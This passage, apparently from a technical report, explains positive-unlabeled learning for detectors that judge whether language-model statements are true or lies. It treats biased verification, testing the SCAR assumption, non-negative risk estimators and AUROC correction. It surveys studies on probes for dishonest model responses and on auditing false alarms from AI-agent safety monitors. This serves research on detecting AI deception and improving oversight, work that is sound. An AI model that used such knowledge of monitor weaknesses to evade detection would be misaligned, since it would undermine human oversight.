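| Hard | 30% | 1,500 | 75 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

An easy statement that is probably false now scores 0.525, and a hard statement that is probably true scores 0.225. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector would accept the easy statement and flag the hard one. An easy statement outranks every hard one if its probability of being true exceeds 1/7, the ratio of the two propensities.

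Ranking the four kinds of statements by their real chance of being true gives an AUROC of 0.81, while the classifier's ranking gives 0.66. The classifier's ranking is still correct within each half, so a team that tested the detector only on easy subjects wouldn't notice the problem.

Class-prior estimation also fails. Statements of the first kind make up 25% of all statements but 66% of the verified ones, so the largest share of truths that seems consistent with the data is 0.25/0.66, or 38%. This would mean that at least 62% of statements are false, but the actual share is 40%.

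### Only the product is visible

The weaker assumption, SAR, allows the propensity to depend on the features x. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* proposed it for tasks such as medical diagnosis and web page classification. But SAR also fails if verification depends on something that x doesn't contain, such as which employee was on duty and what that person knew.

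Even when SAR holds, the data determine only the product e(x) · P(true | x). The output of 0.045 in the table fits a 90% chance of truth with a propensity of 5%, 30% with 15%, or 4.5% with 100%. In the last case the team has verified every truth, so everything it hasn't verified is false. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, point out that this trivial solution always fits. Without further assumptions, the data show only that a statement's probability of being true is at least g(x).

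Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, add that a fitting procedure can swap the two factors without changing how well the model fits. The team's supposed truth detector would then rank statements by how likely people are to verify them.

Irreducibility and anchor sets made α identifiable under SCAR, but Gerych and colleagues prove that an unrestricted propensity remains unidentifiable under both. It becomes identifiable if truths and falsehoods never share features. Every statement's chance of being true is then 0 or 1, and the classifier's output equals the propensity wherever that output is above zero. Sincere errors that look like truths violate this condition. Truths with a propensity near zero also violate it in practice, because a finite sample can't distinguish them from falsehoods.

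### Ways to separate the two factors

#### Known propensities

If the team knows each propensity e(x), it can weight every verified truth by 1/e(x). The 300 verified truths on hard subjects then count as 300/0.05 = 6,000, and the 2,100 on easy subjects count as 2,100/0.35 = 6,000, which are the correct totals.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* uses the propensities to weight the training data. A verified truth with propensity e counts as 1/e truths and 1 − 1/e falsehoods, and each unverified statement counts as one falsehood. The team verifies one in 20 hard truths on average, so e is 1/20 for these statements. Out of 20 hard truths, the verified one counts as 20 truths and −19 falsehoods, and the other 19 count as 19 falsehoods, for a total of 20 truths and no falsehoods.

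Errors in the propensities matter most when the estimates are too low. If the team took the 5% propensity for 10%, it would count 3,000 hard truths instead of the correct 6,000. If it took it for 2.5%, it would count 12,000. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the weights to sum to 1, which cancels any error that changes all propensities by the same factor. Adding such weights to a standard PU method, with estimated propensities, raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on images of handwritten digits with biased labels, but by less than one percentage point on photographs and on Alzheimer's data. *PUe* estimates the propensities with a network trained to separate labeled examples from unlabeled ones. Such a network learns the propensity multiplied by the probability that the example is positive, which equals the propensity only for examples that are certain to be positive.

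Teams usually know the propensities only when they designed the sampling, in which case they also get labeled falsehoods and don't need PU learning. A team could estimate the propensities of an existing database by collecting truths on each subject from an independent source and counting how many the database contains. If it contains 10 of 200 truths on hard subjects, the propensity for hard subjects is about 5%. This assumes the independent source doesn't favor the same truths as the database.

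#### Different features for each factor

Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients whose records could end before a doctor diagnosed them. Each patient had four features. Two determined who would eventually develop a condition, and the other two determined how soon a diagnosis would follow. A PU model that could use only the two timing features to estimate the propensity, the chance that a true case is recorded as diagnosed, performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the real outcomes. The model failed completely when it could use all four features to estimate both the propensity and the chance of developing the condition.

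A team could similarly let the propensity depend only on a statement's length and its subject's fame. Two statements that match on both have the same propensity, so the ratio of their outputs is the ratio of their chances of being true. If truth doesn't depend on length or fame, the data determine the whole ranking. But models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so truth probably does depend on fame. In that case, the data determine the ranking only among statements of the same length about equally famous subjects.

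To compare across groups, the team needs another assumption, such as that each group contains some statements that are certain to be true. The highest output in each group then equals that group's propensity. No statement in the table is certain to be true, but dividing each output by its group's maximum, 0.315 or 0.045, gives 1 and 0.33 in both groups. Because the best statements happen to be equally reliable in both groups, this restores the ranking, but not the probabilities. Gerych and colleagues describe an earlier method with a similar assumption, that the propensity is constant within each cluster of positive examples.

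#### Propensities that rise with clarity

Selective verification doesn't harm the ranking if people are more likely to verify clearer truths. Bekker and Davis call this the probabilistic gap assumption, under which the propensity increases with P(true | x). The product of the two then also increases with P(true | x), so the classifier still ranks statements correctly.

The probabilities remain undetermined. Gerych and colleagues show that an output of 0.0625, for instance, could be 0.25 × 0.25 or a 50% chance of truth with a propensity of 12.5%, and both solutions can belong to a model with the right order. They get a unique answer by assuming that the propensity is exactly proportional to clarity, e(x) = k · P(true | x), and that some statements are certain to be true. The highest output is then k, and

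P(true | x) = √(g(x)/k)

With k = 0.36, an output of 0.09 means a 50% chance of being true. Dividing 0.09 by the highest output, as under SCAR, would give 25%. On Yelp reviews with propensities set by this rule, the method estimated the propensity with an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for a method that assumed it was constant.

For verified truths, the assumption requires that people most often check the statements whose truth is clearest from the model's activations. The hard statements in the table violate this assumption. The model may very clearly represent a fact about an obscure river that nobody bothers to look up.

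The assumption may suit caught lies better, since people are more likely to catch obvious ones. But people recognize these lies by clumsiness in the text, and a detector that reads activations needs the lie to be clear in the activations too. A fluent lie could be obvious in the activations even if no reader catches it.

#### Confidence scores

Kumagai and colleagues use a confidence supplied with each labeled example instead of assuming a form for the propensity. The confidence is the probability that an example with the same features is positive. Dividing the classifier's output by the confidence gives the propensity, so they weight each example by confidence divided by output. For example, a verified hard truth with a confidence of 0.9 and an output of 0.045 has a propensity of 0.05 and gets a weight of 20. They prove that the best possible ranking still minimizes their training objective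 when the confidences are systematically too high or too low, as long as the confidences put the examples in the right order.

They suggest taking confidences from several annotators or from automatic labelers, including language models. For verified truths, the team would have to record the confidences before checking the statements, because a fact-checker who has just confirmed a statement will be nearly certain of it. If the team uses the model's own confidence, popular misconceptions could distort the order.

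None of these weights can help when the propensity is zero. If people never verify a certain kind of true statement, the labeled set contains no examples of it to weight. This could be the case for honest statements in the contexts where a model has the most incentive to lie.

### Testing for SCAR

A team can't rule out SCAR from PU data alone, because it can always set c to the highest output and attribute lower outputs to lower chances of being true. For the four kinds of statement in the table, c would be 0.315, and their chances of being true would be 100%, 33%, 14% and 5%. These values fit the data exactly and imply that 38% of the statements are true.

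But if the team knows the class prior (60% of the statements are true), c must be 2,400/12,000 = 0.2, and an output of 0.315 is impossible under SCAR.

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, assume a known class prior and compare the verified truths with an estimate of all truths. In the example, their test has five steps:

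1. Train a classifier to separate verified from unverified statements, and sort the unverified ones by score.
2. Count the top 9,600 as true. Together with the 2,400 verified truths, this makes the expected 12,000.
3. Measure how much the features of the verified truths differ from those of all 12,000.
4. Select each of the 12,000 with a probability of 20%, measure the same difference for the selected statements, and repeat this a few hundred times.
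5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the simulated ones.

With the paper's recommended statistic, the test kept false rejections at or below the intended rate on all seven real datasets. When the propensity was set to depend weakly on one feature, the test detected the dependence in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset, and when the dependence was stronger, it did so in 57% to 100%. The test rejected SCAR too often when the assumed class prior was too high, because falsehoods then entered the set of supposed truths.

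The second step also relies on SCAR, because sorting by score puts likely truths first only if the classifier ranks statements correctly. In the example, the top 9,600 statements include every unverified easy statement, even the probably false ones. So 83% of the supposed truths are easy, when the real figure is 50%. Of the verified truths, 87.5% are easy, so the measured gap is 4 percentage points instead of 37.5. With 2,400 verified truths, the test would still reject SCAR. With 240, the gap would be about two standard errors instead of thirteen, so the test could easily miss a sevenfold difference in propensity.

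*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) tests for SCAR without needing to know the class prior. The method builds several sets of likely truths, each with a different limit on its false discovery rate (the expected share of falsehoods among the statements it accepts), rather than taking a fixed number of top-scoring statements. It runs a simulation-based test of SCAR on each set and combines the results with a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. The paper proves that each set's false discovery rate is controlled and that the combined test is valid. In the paper's experiments, the test reliably distinguished SCAR from SAR.

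Any PU data is consistent with SCAR when the class prior is unknown, so this test also requires an assumption about which unverified statements are true. Limiting the falsehoods in a set doesn't ensure that it includes every kind of truth. A set could be free of falsehoods but contain only easy truths, and the verified truths might match it closely because they are also easy. A rejection is therefore more informative than a pass. A team could get better evidence by checking a random sample of, say, 300 unverified statements and comparing the truths it finds with those it had already verified.

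### Errors among the verified truths

Falsehoods mistakenly verified as true can distort both a detector's ranking and the estimate of α. Jain and colleagues model these mistakes with one acceptance rate for truths and a lower one for falsehoods. If checkers accept 90% of truths and 5% of falsehoods, and 80% of the statements they check are true, then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.01), or 98.6%, of the accepted statements are true. If only half of the checked statements are true, 94.7% of the accepted ones are.

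Constant error rates like these don't affect the ranking. The probability that checkers accept a statement is

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) · P(true | x)

which still rises with the probability of truth. A team that knew both rates could solve for that probability.

Jain and colleagues assume that, within each class, labeling errors are unrelated to the features. This assumption is doubtful for statements, because fact-checkers are most likely to accept a falsehood when many people believe it. Suppose checkers accept 90% of true statements, 60% of popular misconceptions and 2% of other falsehoods. The detector would then output 0.60 for a group made up entirely of misconceptions, but 0.46 for a group in which half the statements are true and the rest are ordinary falsehoods. It would rank the misconceptions higher, although none of them is true. Weighting by propensity can't fix this, because the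 weights only correct for which truths people verify.

### When a monitor does the selecting

An experiment on AI agents comes close to the worst case of selective labeling. Safety monitors read the record of an agent's actions and observations and raise an alarm if it looks unsafe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms were false, depending on the dataset and monitor. They wanted to rank the alarms so that reviewers would see the false ones first.

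Their labeled class was safe runs, with 40 human-verified examples for each combination of dataset and monitor. These examples had all passed the monitor, but the safe runs they wanted to find had all triggered an alarm. Those runs therefore had a propensity of zero, and no weighting of the 40 examples could make the examples representative of them.

They adjusted the examples instead. They trained a classifier to separate the known-safe runs from the alarms, then shifted each known-safe run's internal representation to the nearest point on the classifier's boundary. When training the ranking model, they compared alarms with a blend of the original and shifted versions. They also reduced the penalty on alarms that might be safe, so that training wouldn't push them to the bottom of the ranking. They then combined the rankings of three separately trained PU models and refined the result using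 similarities between runs.

They compared this with eight existing PU methods on four combinations of dataset and monitor, which together had 510 alarms, 239 of them false. The main measure was average precision, which is high when false alarms rank near the top of the list. A random order would score about 0.47, the share of alarms that were false.

| Ranking method | Average precision | False alarms among the top 5% |
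|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.6444 | 22.7 of 27 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 0.5917 | 17.0 |
| A language model that judged each run again | 0.5778 | 18.0 |
| nnPU, a widely used PU method | 0.5341 | 12.7 |
| The monitor's own score | 0.5339 | 12.0 |

The standard method nnPU hardly improved on the monitor's score, as we would expect if it had learned to reproduce the monitor's decisions. But the correction for selection explains only part of the gain. Without the additions, the ranking model scored 0.584. The adjusted examples and reduced penalties raised this to 0.604, and combining and refining the rankings added the remaining 0.04. The language model was also small and old (Qwen2.5-7B), so a current one might well do better.

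On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, the method again beat PULDA, scoring 0.287 to PULDA's 0.244. Average precision on the four original combinations also rose with more verified examples, from 0.593 with 10 known-safe runs to 0.665 with 80.

These results are about safety alarms, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on true and false statements. A truth detector would face the same problem if a team collected its verified truths with an automatic fact-checker and then looked for truths among the statements the fact-checker rejected.

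## Training a detector, setting its threshold and checking it

If the verified truths are a representative sample of all truths, as SCAR requires, a team can train a detector and set its false-alarm rate without any labeled falsehoods. Only some of this work requires knowing α, the share of truths in the pool, which is often the number the team knows least about.

### An error rate without labeled falsehoods

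Let m be the share of truths that a detector flags as false, and q the share of falsehoods that it passes as true. Its error rate on the pool is

R = αm + (1 − α)q

The team can measure m on the verified truths, but it has no falsehoods on which to measure q. It can measure v, the share of the whole pool that the detector passes:

v = α(1 − m) + (1 − α)q

Solving this for (1 − α)q and substituting gives a formula without q, which appears in the work of du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*:

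R = 2αm + v − α

The earlier probe flagged 10% of the verified truths and passed 74% of the pool. If α is 0.8, its error rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.74 − 0.8 = 0.10. That matches the direct count of 800 flagged truths and 200 passed falsehoods among 10,000 statements.

Training requires a penalty that changes gradually with the detector's score, because a plain count of errors gives no indication of how to adjust the weights. Let L_T(true) be the average penalty on the verified truths when the target answer is "true", and L_T(false) the average when the target is "false". L_U(false) is the average over the pool when the target is "false". The same substitution gives

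R = αL_T(true) + [L_U(false) − αL_T(false)]

The bracketed term is the penalty computed as if the whole pool were false, minus the part contributed by the pool's true statements. The full expression is called the unbiased PU risk because, for a fixed detector, its average over repeated samples equals the real risk.

The shorter formula works for training only if the penalties for the two answers always add up to a constant. The hinge loss, a popular penalty, doesn't meet this condition, and du Plessis and colleagues show that it therefore adds an unwanted term that grows with α. They compared it with a suitable penalty on handwritten zeros and sevens, with 90% of the pool in the labeled class. The suitable penalty gave an error rate of 1.78%. The hinge loss gave 9.92% because the classifier put every digit in the labeled class, just as a truth detector with the same fault would classify every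 statement as true.

### When the estimated risk is negative

The subtraction can make the estimated error rate badly wrong when the classifier is very flexible. Suppose a large network memorizes the 1,000 verified truths and passes all of them, but flags every statement in the pool. Then m and v are both zero, and the formula gives an error rate of −α, or −80%. The real error rate on the pool is 80%, because the network has flagged all 8,000 truths in it.

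The bracket estimates (1 − α) times the average penalty on falsehoods, which can't be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

R = αL_T(true) + max{0, L_U(false) − αL_T(false)}

During training, when a small batch makes the bracket negative, their algorithm adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorization. The corrected estimate is too high on average, but they prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the detector's real penalty on falsehoods stays above some positive number.

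They tested the correction with neural networks on four datasets, using 1,000 labeled examples and the full training set as the pool. The uncorrected risk led to serious overfitting on all four, and the correction fixed it. On three datasets, the corrected method also beat ordinary training on 1,000 labeled examples of one class and roughly 250 to 560 of the other. The two were about equal on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts and the only text dataset. In every test, the labeled class made up 40% to 50% of the pool, and they gave the method that share.

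Kiryo and colleagues note that linear classifiers usually don't overfit in this way. But a linear probe with 4,096 inputs per statement can normally separate any set of verified truths from any pool if the two together contain fewer than 4,096 statements. A team with so little data would need the correction or a strong penalty on large weights. The retraining method of Garg and colleagues, which removes the most truth-like statements from the pool, can also limit memorization.

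### A wrong α moves the cutoff

All of these training methods need a value for α. If the team uses an estimate α̂, it minimizes 2α̂m + v, the same quantity that Mansouri and Ben-David analyze with γ in place of 2α̂. Substituting the expression for v gives, apart from a constant,

(2α̂ − α)m + (1 − α)q

The best detector by this measure passes a statement when (2α̂ − α)P_T(x) is greater than (1 − α)P_F(x). This rearranges to

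P(true | x) > α/(2α̂)

With the correct α, the cutoff is 0.5, so the detector passes any statement that is more likely true than false. The table shows what happens with other estimates of α.

| Real α | Estimate | Probability of truth a statement needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Du Plessis and colleagues find that the detector flags everything if the labeled class's share of the pool is estimated at half its real value or less. They also conclude that a rough estimate is enough when the labeled class dominates the pool. This helps truth detectors, because most of a model's statements are usually true.

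Estimates of the share of truths tend to be too high when they are based on verified truths, because they count falsehoods that look like truths as truths. In the earlier example with sincere errors, the real share was 0.7 and the estimate was 0.8. The cutoff would then be 0.44, and the detector would pass some statements more likely to be false than true.

In practice, overestimating α can even help. Kiryo and colleagues trained with values of α up to 20% too low or too high, and the low values hurt performance more. On three of the four datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high gave the best result. They attribute this to a higher value strengthening the non-negative correction, which reduces overfitting.

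A cutoff of 0.5 also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a falsehood is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the detector should pass only statements with at least a 90% chance of being true. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) shows that a change in the class prior is equivalent to a change in the relative weights of the two errors. For instance, if the share of truths falls from 80% to 50%, the cutoff on the old probabilities should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, as it would if missing a falsehood became four times as bad as raising a false alarm.

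None of these changes affects how the best detector ranks statements. But if a linear probe can't represent the best ranking, training it with a different α may also change its direction, and therefore its ranking.

### Comparing detectors by AUROC

A team can compare two rankings without knowing α. Suppose it computes an AUROC for the pool against the verified truths, as if every statement in the pool were false. Each comparison involves one statement from the pool and one verified truth. With probability 1 − α the pool statement is a falsehood, and the detector scores it higher with probability A, the real AUROC. With probability α it is a truth, and either of two random truths is equally likely to score higher (counting ties as half). Therefore

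observed AUROC = α/2 + (1 − α)A

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives this relation and its inverse, A = (observed − α/2)/(1 − α). If 10% of the pool is false, a detector with a real AUROC of 0.95 has an observed AUROC of 0.45 + 0.095 = 0.545, and even a perfect detector reaches only 0.55. An observed AUROC barely above chance may therefore come from an excellent detector.

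A detector with a higher real AUROC also has a higher observed one, whatever α is. Wang and colleagues prove this for both the two-sample and the one-sample setting. But the differences become very small when falsehoods are rare, because

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α)(A − 0.5)

With 1,000 verified truths and 10,000 pool statements, the observed AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01 when it is close to 0.5. If 10% of the pool is false, converting to the real AUROC multiplies this error by ten, so an estimate of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.1. Reducing that to 0.02 would take more than 20,000 verified truths and a much larger pool. Comparisons between two detectors are somewhat more precise when both score the same statements, because part of the sampling error cancels.

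Converting the observed AUROC to the real one also requires α. An observed AUROC of 0.545 means a real AUROC of 0.95 if α is 0.9, but only 0.80 if α is 0.85. If α were 0.92, the real AUROC would be 1.06, which is impossible, so the observed AUROC gives another lower bound on the share of falsehoods. Before allowing for sampling error, that bound is 2 × 0.545 − 1 = 9%.

Jain and colleagues extend the relation to verified sets that contain mistakes. If a share b of the verified truths are actually true, the factor 1 − α becomes b − α. With b = 0.95 and α = 0.9, a detector with a real AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.5225. Their theorem assumes that b is greater than α. If 5% of the verified set is false but only 1% of the pool is, the factor is −0.04. The same detector then scores 0.482, while random guessing scores 0.5, so choosing the higher score would select the worse detector.

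### Setting a false-alarm rate

A detector needs a threshold as well as a ranking. The team can set one using only the verified truths, by choosing the score that flags 1% of them. Under SCAR, that threshold also flags about 1% of the truths in the pool. But with 1,000 verified truths, the threshold depends on only ten statements, and the real false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

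Suppose this threshold flags 5% of the pool, or 500 of 10,000 statements. The pool can't contain more than 10,000 truths, so at most 100 of the flags are false alarms. At least 400 of the 500 flags, or 80%, must then be correct. In general, if the detector flags a share t of the truths and a share u of the pool,

share of flags that are correct = 1 − αt/u ≥ 1 − t/u

The guarantee doesn't depend on α, but the share of falsehoods that the detector catches does:

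share of falsehoods caught = (u − αt)/(1 − α)

| α | Falsehoods in the pool | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of falsehoods caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 95 | 405 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 90 | 410 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 80 | 420 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 50 | 450 | 9% |

The team has the same data in all four rows. Between 81% and 90% of the flags are correct, so a reviewer who reads them will be impressed in every case. But the detector has found most of the falsehoods in the top row and missed 4,550 of them in the bottom row.

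Estimating α from the same data tends to make the detector look better than it is. Overestimating α inflates the estimated share of falsehoods caught, so a team that puts α at 0.9 when it is 0.8 will believe its detector catches 41% of falsehoods when it catches 21%. If the estimate of α is an upper limit, the estimated share caught is also only an upper limit.

Comparing detectors is again easier. If a second detector with the same false-alarm rate flags only 4% of the pool, the ratio of falsehoods caught by the first to those caught by the second is (0.05 − 0.01α)/(0.04 − 0.01α). This ratio is between 1.25 and 1.33 for any α the data allow, so the first detector catches 25% to 33% more falsehoods, but the team can't tell whether either detector catches most of them.

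### When the verified truths are too easy

If the verified truths are mostly easy ones, the guarantee about correct flags can fail badly. Suppose they all concern easy subjects, and the threshold flags 1% of easy truths but 8% of hard ones. Suppose also that 95% of the statements in the pool are true, half of them on easy subjects and half on hard ones. Among 10,000 statements, the detector wrongly flags about 48 easy truths and 380 hard ones. If it flags 500 statements in total, about 14% of the flags are correct, while the team believes that at least 80% are.

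The guarantee holds as long as the detector flags the verified truths at least as often as the other truths, which is a weaker condition than full SCAR. A team could therefore protect itself by verifying more hard truths than a random sample would contain, which would make the guarantee too cautious but still valid. It could also check 100 of the flagged statements by hand, which would immediately distinguish 80% from 14%. Finding out how many falsehoods the detector misses takes much more work, because they are scattered among the 9,500 statements it didn't flag.

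Comparing detectors by AUROC can also mislead. Suppose 87.5% of the verified truths concern easy subjects, compared with half of the pool. A detector that only flags hard subjects would get an observed AUROC of 0.69. If 10% of the pool is false and truth doesn't depend on the subject, a perfect truth detector would get about 0.55. A team that picked the detector with the higher AUROC would therefore pick the wrong one. Computing the AUROC separately within each subject would remove this error, but not errors caused by differences the team hadn't noticed.

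### Choosing among trained models

Training usually produces many candidate detectors that differ in layer, learning rate and number of training steps. HaloScope used 100 labeled answers to choose among its settings. Wang and colleagues found that many PU papers also chose their settings using validation data with labels of both classes, although the methods are meant for people who have no such labels.

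Their benchmark compares 17 PU algorithms on image and tabular data and selects models in two ways that don't use labeled negatives. Proxy accuracy ranks models by 2α(1 − m) + (1 − v), which gives the same ranking as the error formula 2αm + v − α and requires α. Proxy AUROC is the observed AUROC described above and doesn't require α. For comparison, the benchmark also selects models using the real labels. The table gives the test accuracy of five methods on one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

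| Method | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUROC | Chosen with real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-PU, corrected for one-sample data | 87.1% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| VPU, the variational method | 84.9% | 65.7% | 85.8% |
| nnPU, the non-negative risk | 82.0% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| P3MIX-E | 72.7% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

For most methods, using proxy accuracy instead of real labels lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Holistic-PU is the exception, because a paper with real labels could report 82% for it, while a team without them would do barely better than chance.

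Selecting models by proxy AUROC sometimes led to very poor accuracy. The P3MIX-E models selected this way classified every image as positive, yet their real AUROC averaged 0.926, so they ranked the images well but had a useless threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a selection criterion that suits the model's purpose. A team without a good estimate of α could choose a model by proxy AUROC, discard its threshold and set a new one using the verified truths.

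No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early ones did well. The unbiased risk, corrected for one-sample data, reached 85.9%, close to the best result in the table, when Wang and colleagues chose its settings by proxy accuracy. The choice of method may therefore matter less than the quality of the verified set and of the α estimate. However, the benchmark contains no text or language-model activations.

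### Experiments on lies and hallucinations

Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, apply the PU risk to lies told by people. They use 17,289 private messages from 12 games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. About 4.5% of the messages are lies. They treat lies as the labeled class and all other messages as unlabeled, and set the share of lies in the pool at 5%.

Their detector combines the output of BERT, an older language model, with counts of features such as pronouns and hedging words and with information about the state of the game. They leave BERT unchanged and train only 1,345 weights. The detector reached a macro F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.39 to 0.55 for six other models. (F1 combines the share of lies caught with the share of flags that are correct. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for honest messages.)

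A macro F1 of 0.60 is modest. Marking every message honest would give about 0.49, because the F1 score would be 0.98 for honest messages and zero for lies. If the detector's F1 score for honest messages was around 0.95, its score for lies was only about 0.25.

It is also unclear how much the PU risk contributed, because none of the six other models is the same small network trained with an ordinary loss. Kuwar and colleagues also tuned their detector's threshold on a precision-recall curve, which normally requires labels of both classes. The dataset has such labels, so it didn't require PU learning.

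Training with the PU risk is harder when the labeled class is rare. If only 5% of examples are lies, a detector that calls everything honest has an error rate of 5%, so training can settle on that detector. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) addresses this with a penalty that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on imbalanced data under both SCAR and SAR, and also applies the method to misstatements in companies' financial reports.

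The Truthfulness Separator Vector, the method of *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, combines a few labels with a large pool. It has three stages:

1. Use 32 answers, labeled true or false, to learn a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations at an early or middle layer makes true and false answers form separate clusters at the last layer.
2. Give each unlabeled answer a provisional label according to the nearer cluster, while requiring the overall shares of true and false labels to match a given class prior.
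3. Add the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the original 32, and train the vector again.

The 32 answers include both truths and falsehoods, so this is semi-supervised learning rather than PU learning. The method also used 100 more labeled answers to choose the layer. On TruthfulQA, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.842. The labeled answers alone gave 0.809, and labeling the entire pool gave 0.855.

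The method estimates the class prior as the share of truths among the labeled answers, assuming they are a random sample. With a random sample of 32, this estimate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The error seems to matter little. AUROC was 0.843 with the pool's real share, 0.832 with equal shares assumed, and 0.821 when the researchers picked labeled answers whose proportions were the reverse of the pool's. They attribute this robustness to the selection of confident answers. Another reason may be that AUROC doesn't penalize a misplaced cutoff.

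In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether a probe can learn from one to ten dishonest responses if honest ones are plentiful. They used labels for both classes throughout, so this is ordinary supervised learning. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark that the model had answered correctly when not under pressure. The dishonest responses therefore contradicted what the model appeared to know.

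Training with 340 honest responses, rather than equal numbers of honest and dishonest ones, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.055 for the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 dishonest responses, the gain was only 0.007. For a separate spam-detection task, another language model wrote extra examples of spam. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

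A few labeled falsehoods can be worth more than a large pool. Kiryo and colleagues cite a condition under which PU learning should beat ordinary training on the same truths plus some labeled falsehoods:

α/√n_T + 1/√n_U < (1 − α)/√n_F

where n_T, n_U and n_F are the numbers of verified truths, pool statements and labeled falsehoods. With 1,000 truths, a pool of 10,000 and α = 0.5, PU learning has the advantage until the team has about 375 labeled falsehoods. With α = 0.9, it loses the advantage at seven. The condition compares upper limits on the error, so it is only a rough guide, and the falsehoods must be a representative sample.

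A few caught lies can also make evaluation easier, because a team can compare them with a mostly honest unlabeled pool. If 1% of the pool is lies, a detector with a real AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.946, so correcting for the lies in the pool hardly matters. With ten caught lies, the standard error would be roughly 0.05, half of what it was with 1,000 verified truths and 10% falsehoods. But this comparison tests the detector only on the kinds of lies that people have caught.

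## When the statements change after training

A team may train a detector on one collection of statements and use it on another. Falsehoods may be rarer or more common in the new collection, while truths and falsehoods each look the same as before. The verified truths may differ in topic or style from the statements the team now wants to check. Or the feature the detector uses may no longer track truth. These changes need different remedies, but the team generally can't tell from unlabeled statements which one has happened, as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*.

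### Only the share of falsehoods changes

Let f be the share of falsehoods in the data the team used to calibrate its detector, and f′ the share in the new data. If P_T and P_F stay the same, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of falsehood = old odds × [f′/(1 − f′)] / [f/(1 − f)]

Suppose f was 10% and f′ is 1%. The fraction on the right is then (1/99)/(1/9), or 1/11. A score of 0.5 used to mean even odds of falsehood, but now means odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.083. A statement needs an old score above about 0.917 to be more likely false than true.

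When falsehoods become rarer, the detector's error rates at a fixed threshold don't change, but each flag is less likely to be correct. Among 10,000 statements of which 10% are false, a detector that catches 80% of falsehoods and flags 1% of true statements would raise 800 correct flags and 90 false alarms. If 1% are false, it would raise 80 correct flags and 99 false alarms.

This kind of change is easy to handle if the team knows the new share. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* assumes that the new share is known. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, train without the shares by estimating a density ratio. For a truth detector, this ratio could be P_T(x)/P_U(x), which a team can learn from verified truths and an unlabeled pool. The shares then affect only the cutoff, so the team can adjust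 to a new share without retraining.

The team could also estimate the new share from how often the detector flags new statements. If it flags a share t of truths, c of falsehoods and u′ of the new pool, then

f′ = (u′ − t)/(c − t)

With t = 1%, c = 81% and u′ = 1.8%, the new share is 1%. But the result is very sensitive to t when falsehoods are rare. If t is estimated from 1,000 verified truths, its plausible range is 0.5% to 1.7%, which gives shares from 1.6% down to 0.1%.

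The share of false statements changes in practice. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods than smaller ones, so a share measured on a small model would be too high for a large one. If a team refits a label-free detector on the new statements, the new share can also change which direction the method picks.

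### The verified truths come from elsewhere

When the share of falsehoods changes, the statements themselves usually change too. A model that moves from geography to chemistry will make different errors, and its true statements will also look different. If the team still has only its geography truths, those truths are no longer a sample of the truths in the pool.

Mansouri and Ben-David measure the mismatch by a weight ratio, r. For each relevant region, they divide its share of the verified truths by its share of the pool's truths, and r is the lowest result. If hard subjects account for 12.5% of the verified truths but half of the pool's truths, r is 0.25. They assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors, and that the statements at any given point in activation space are either all true or all false.

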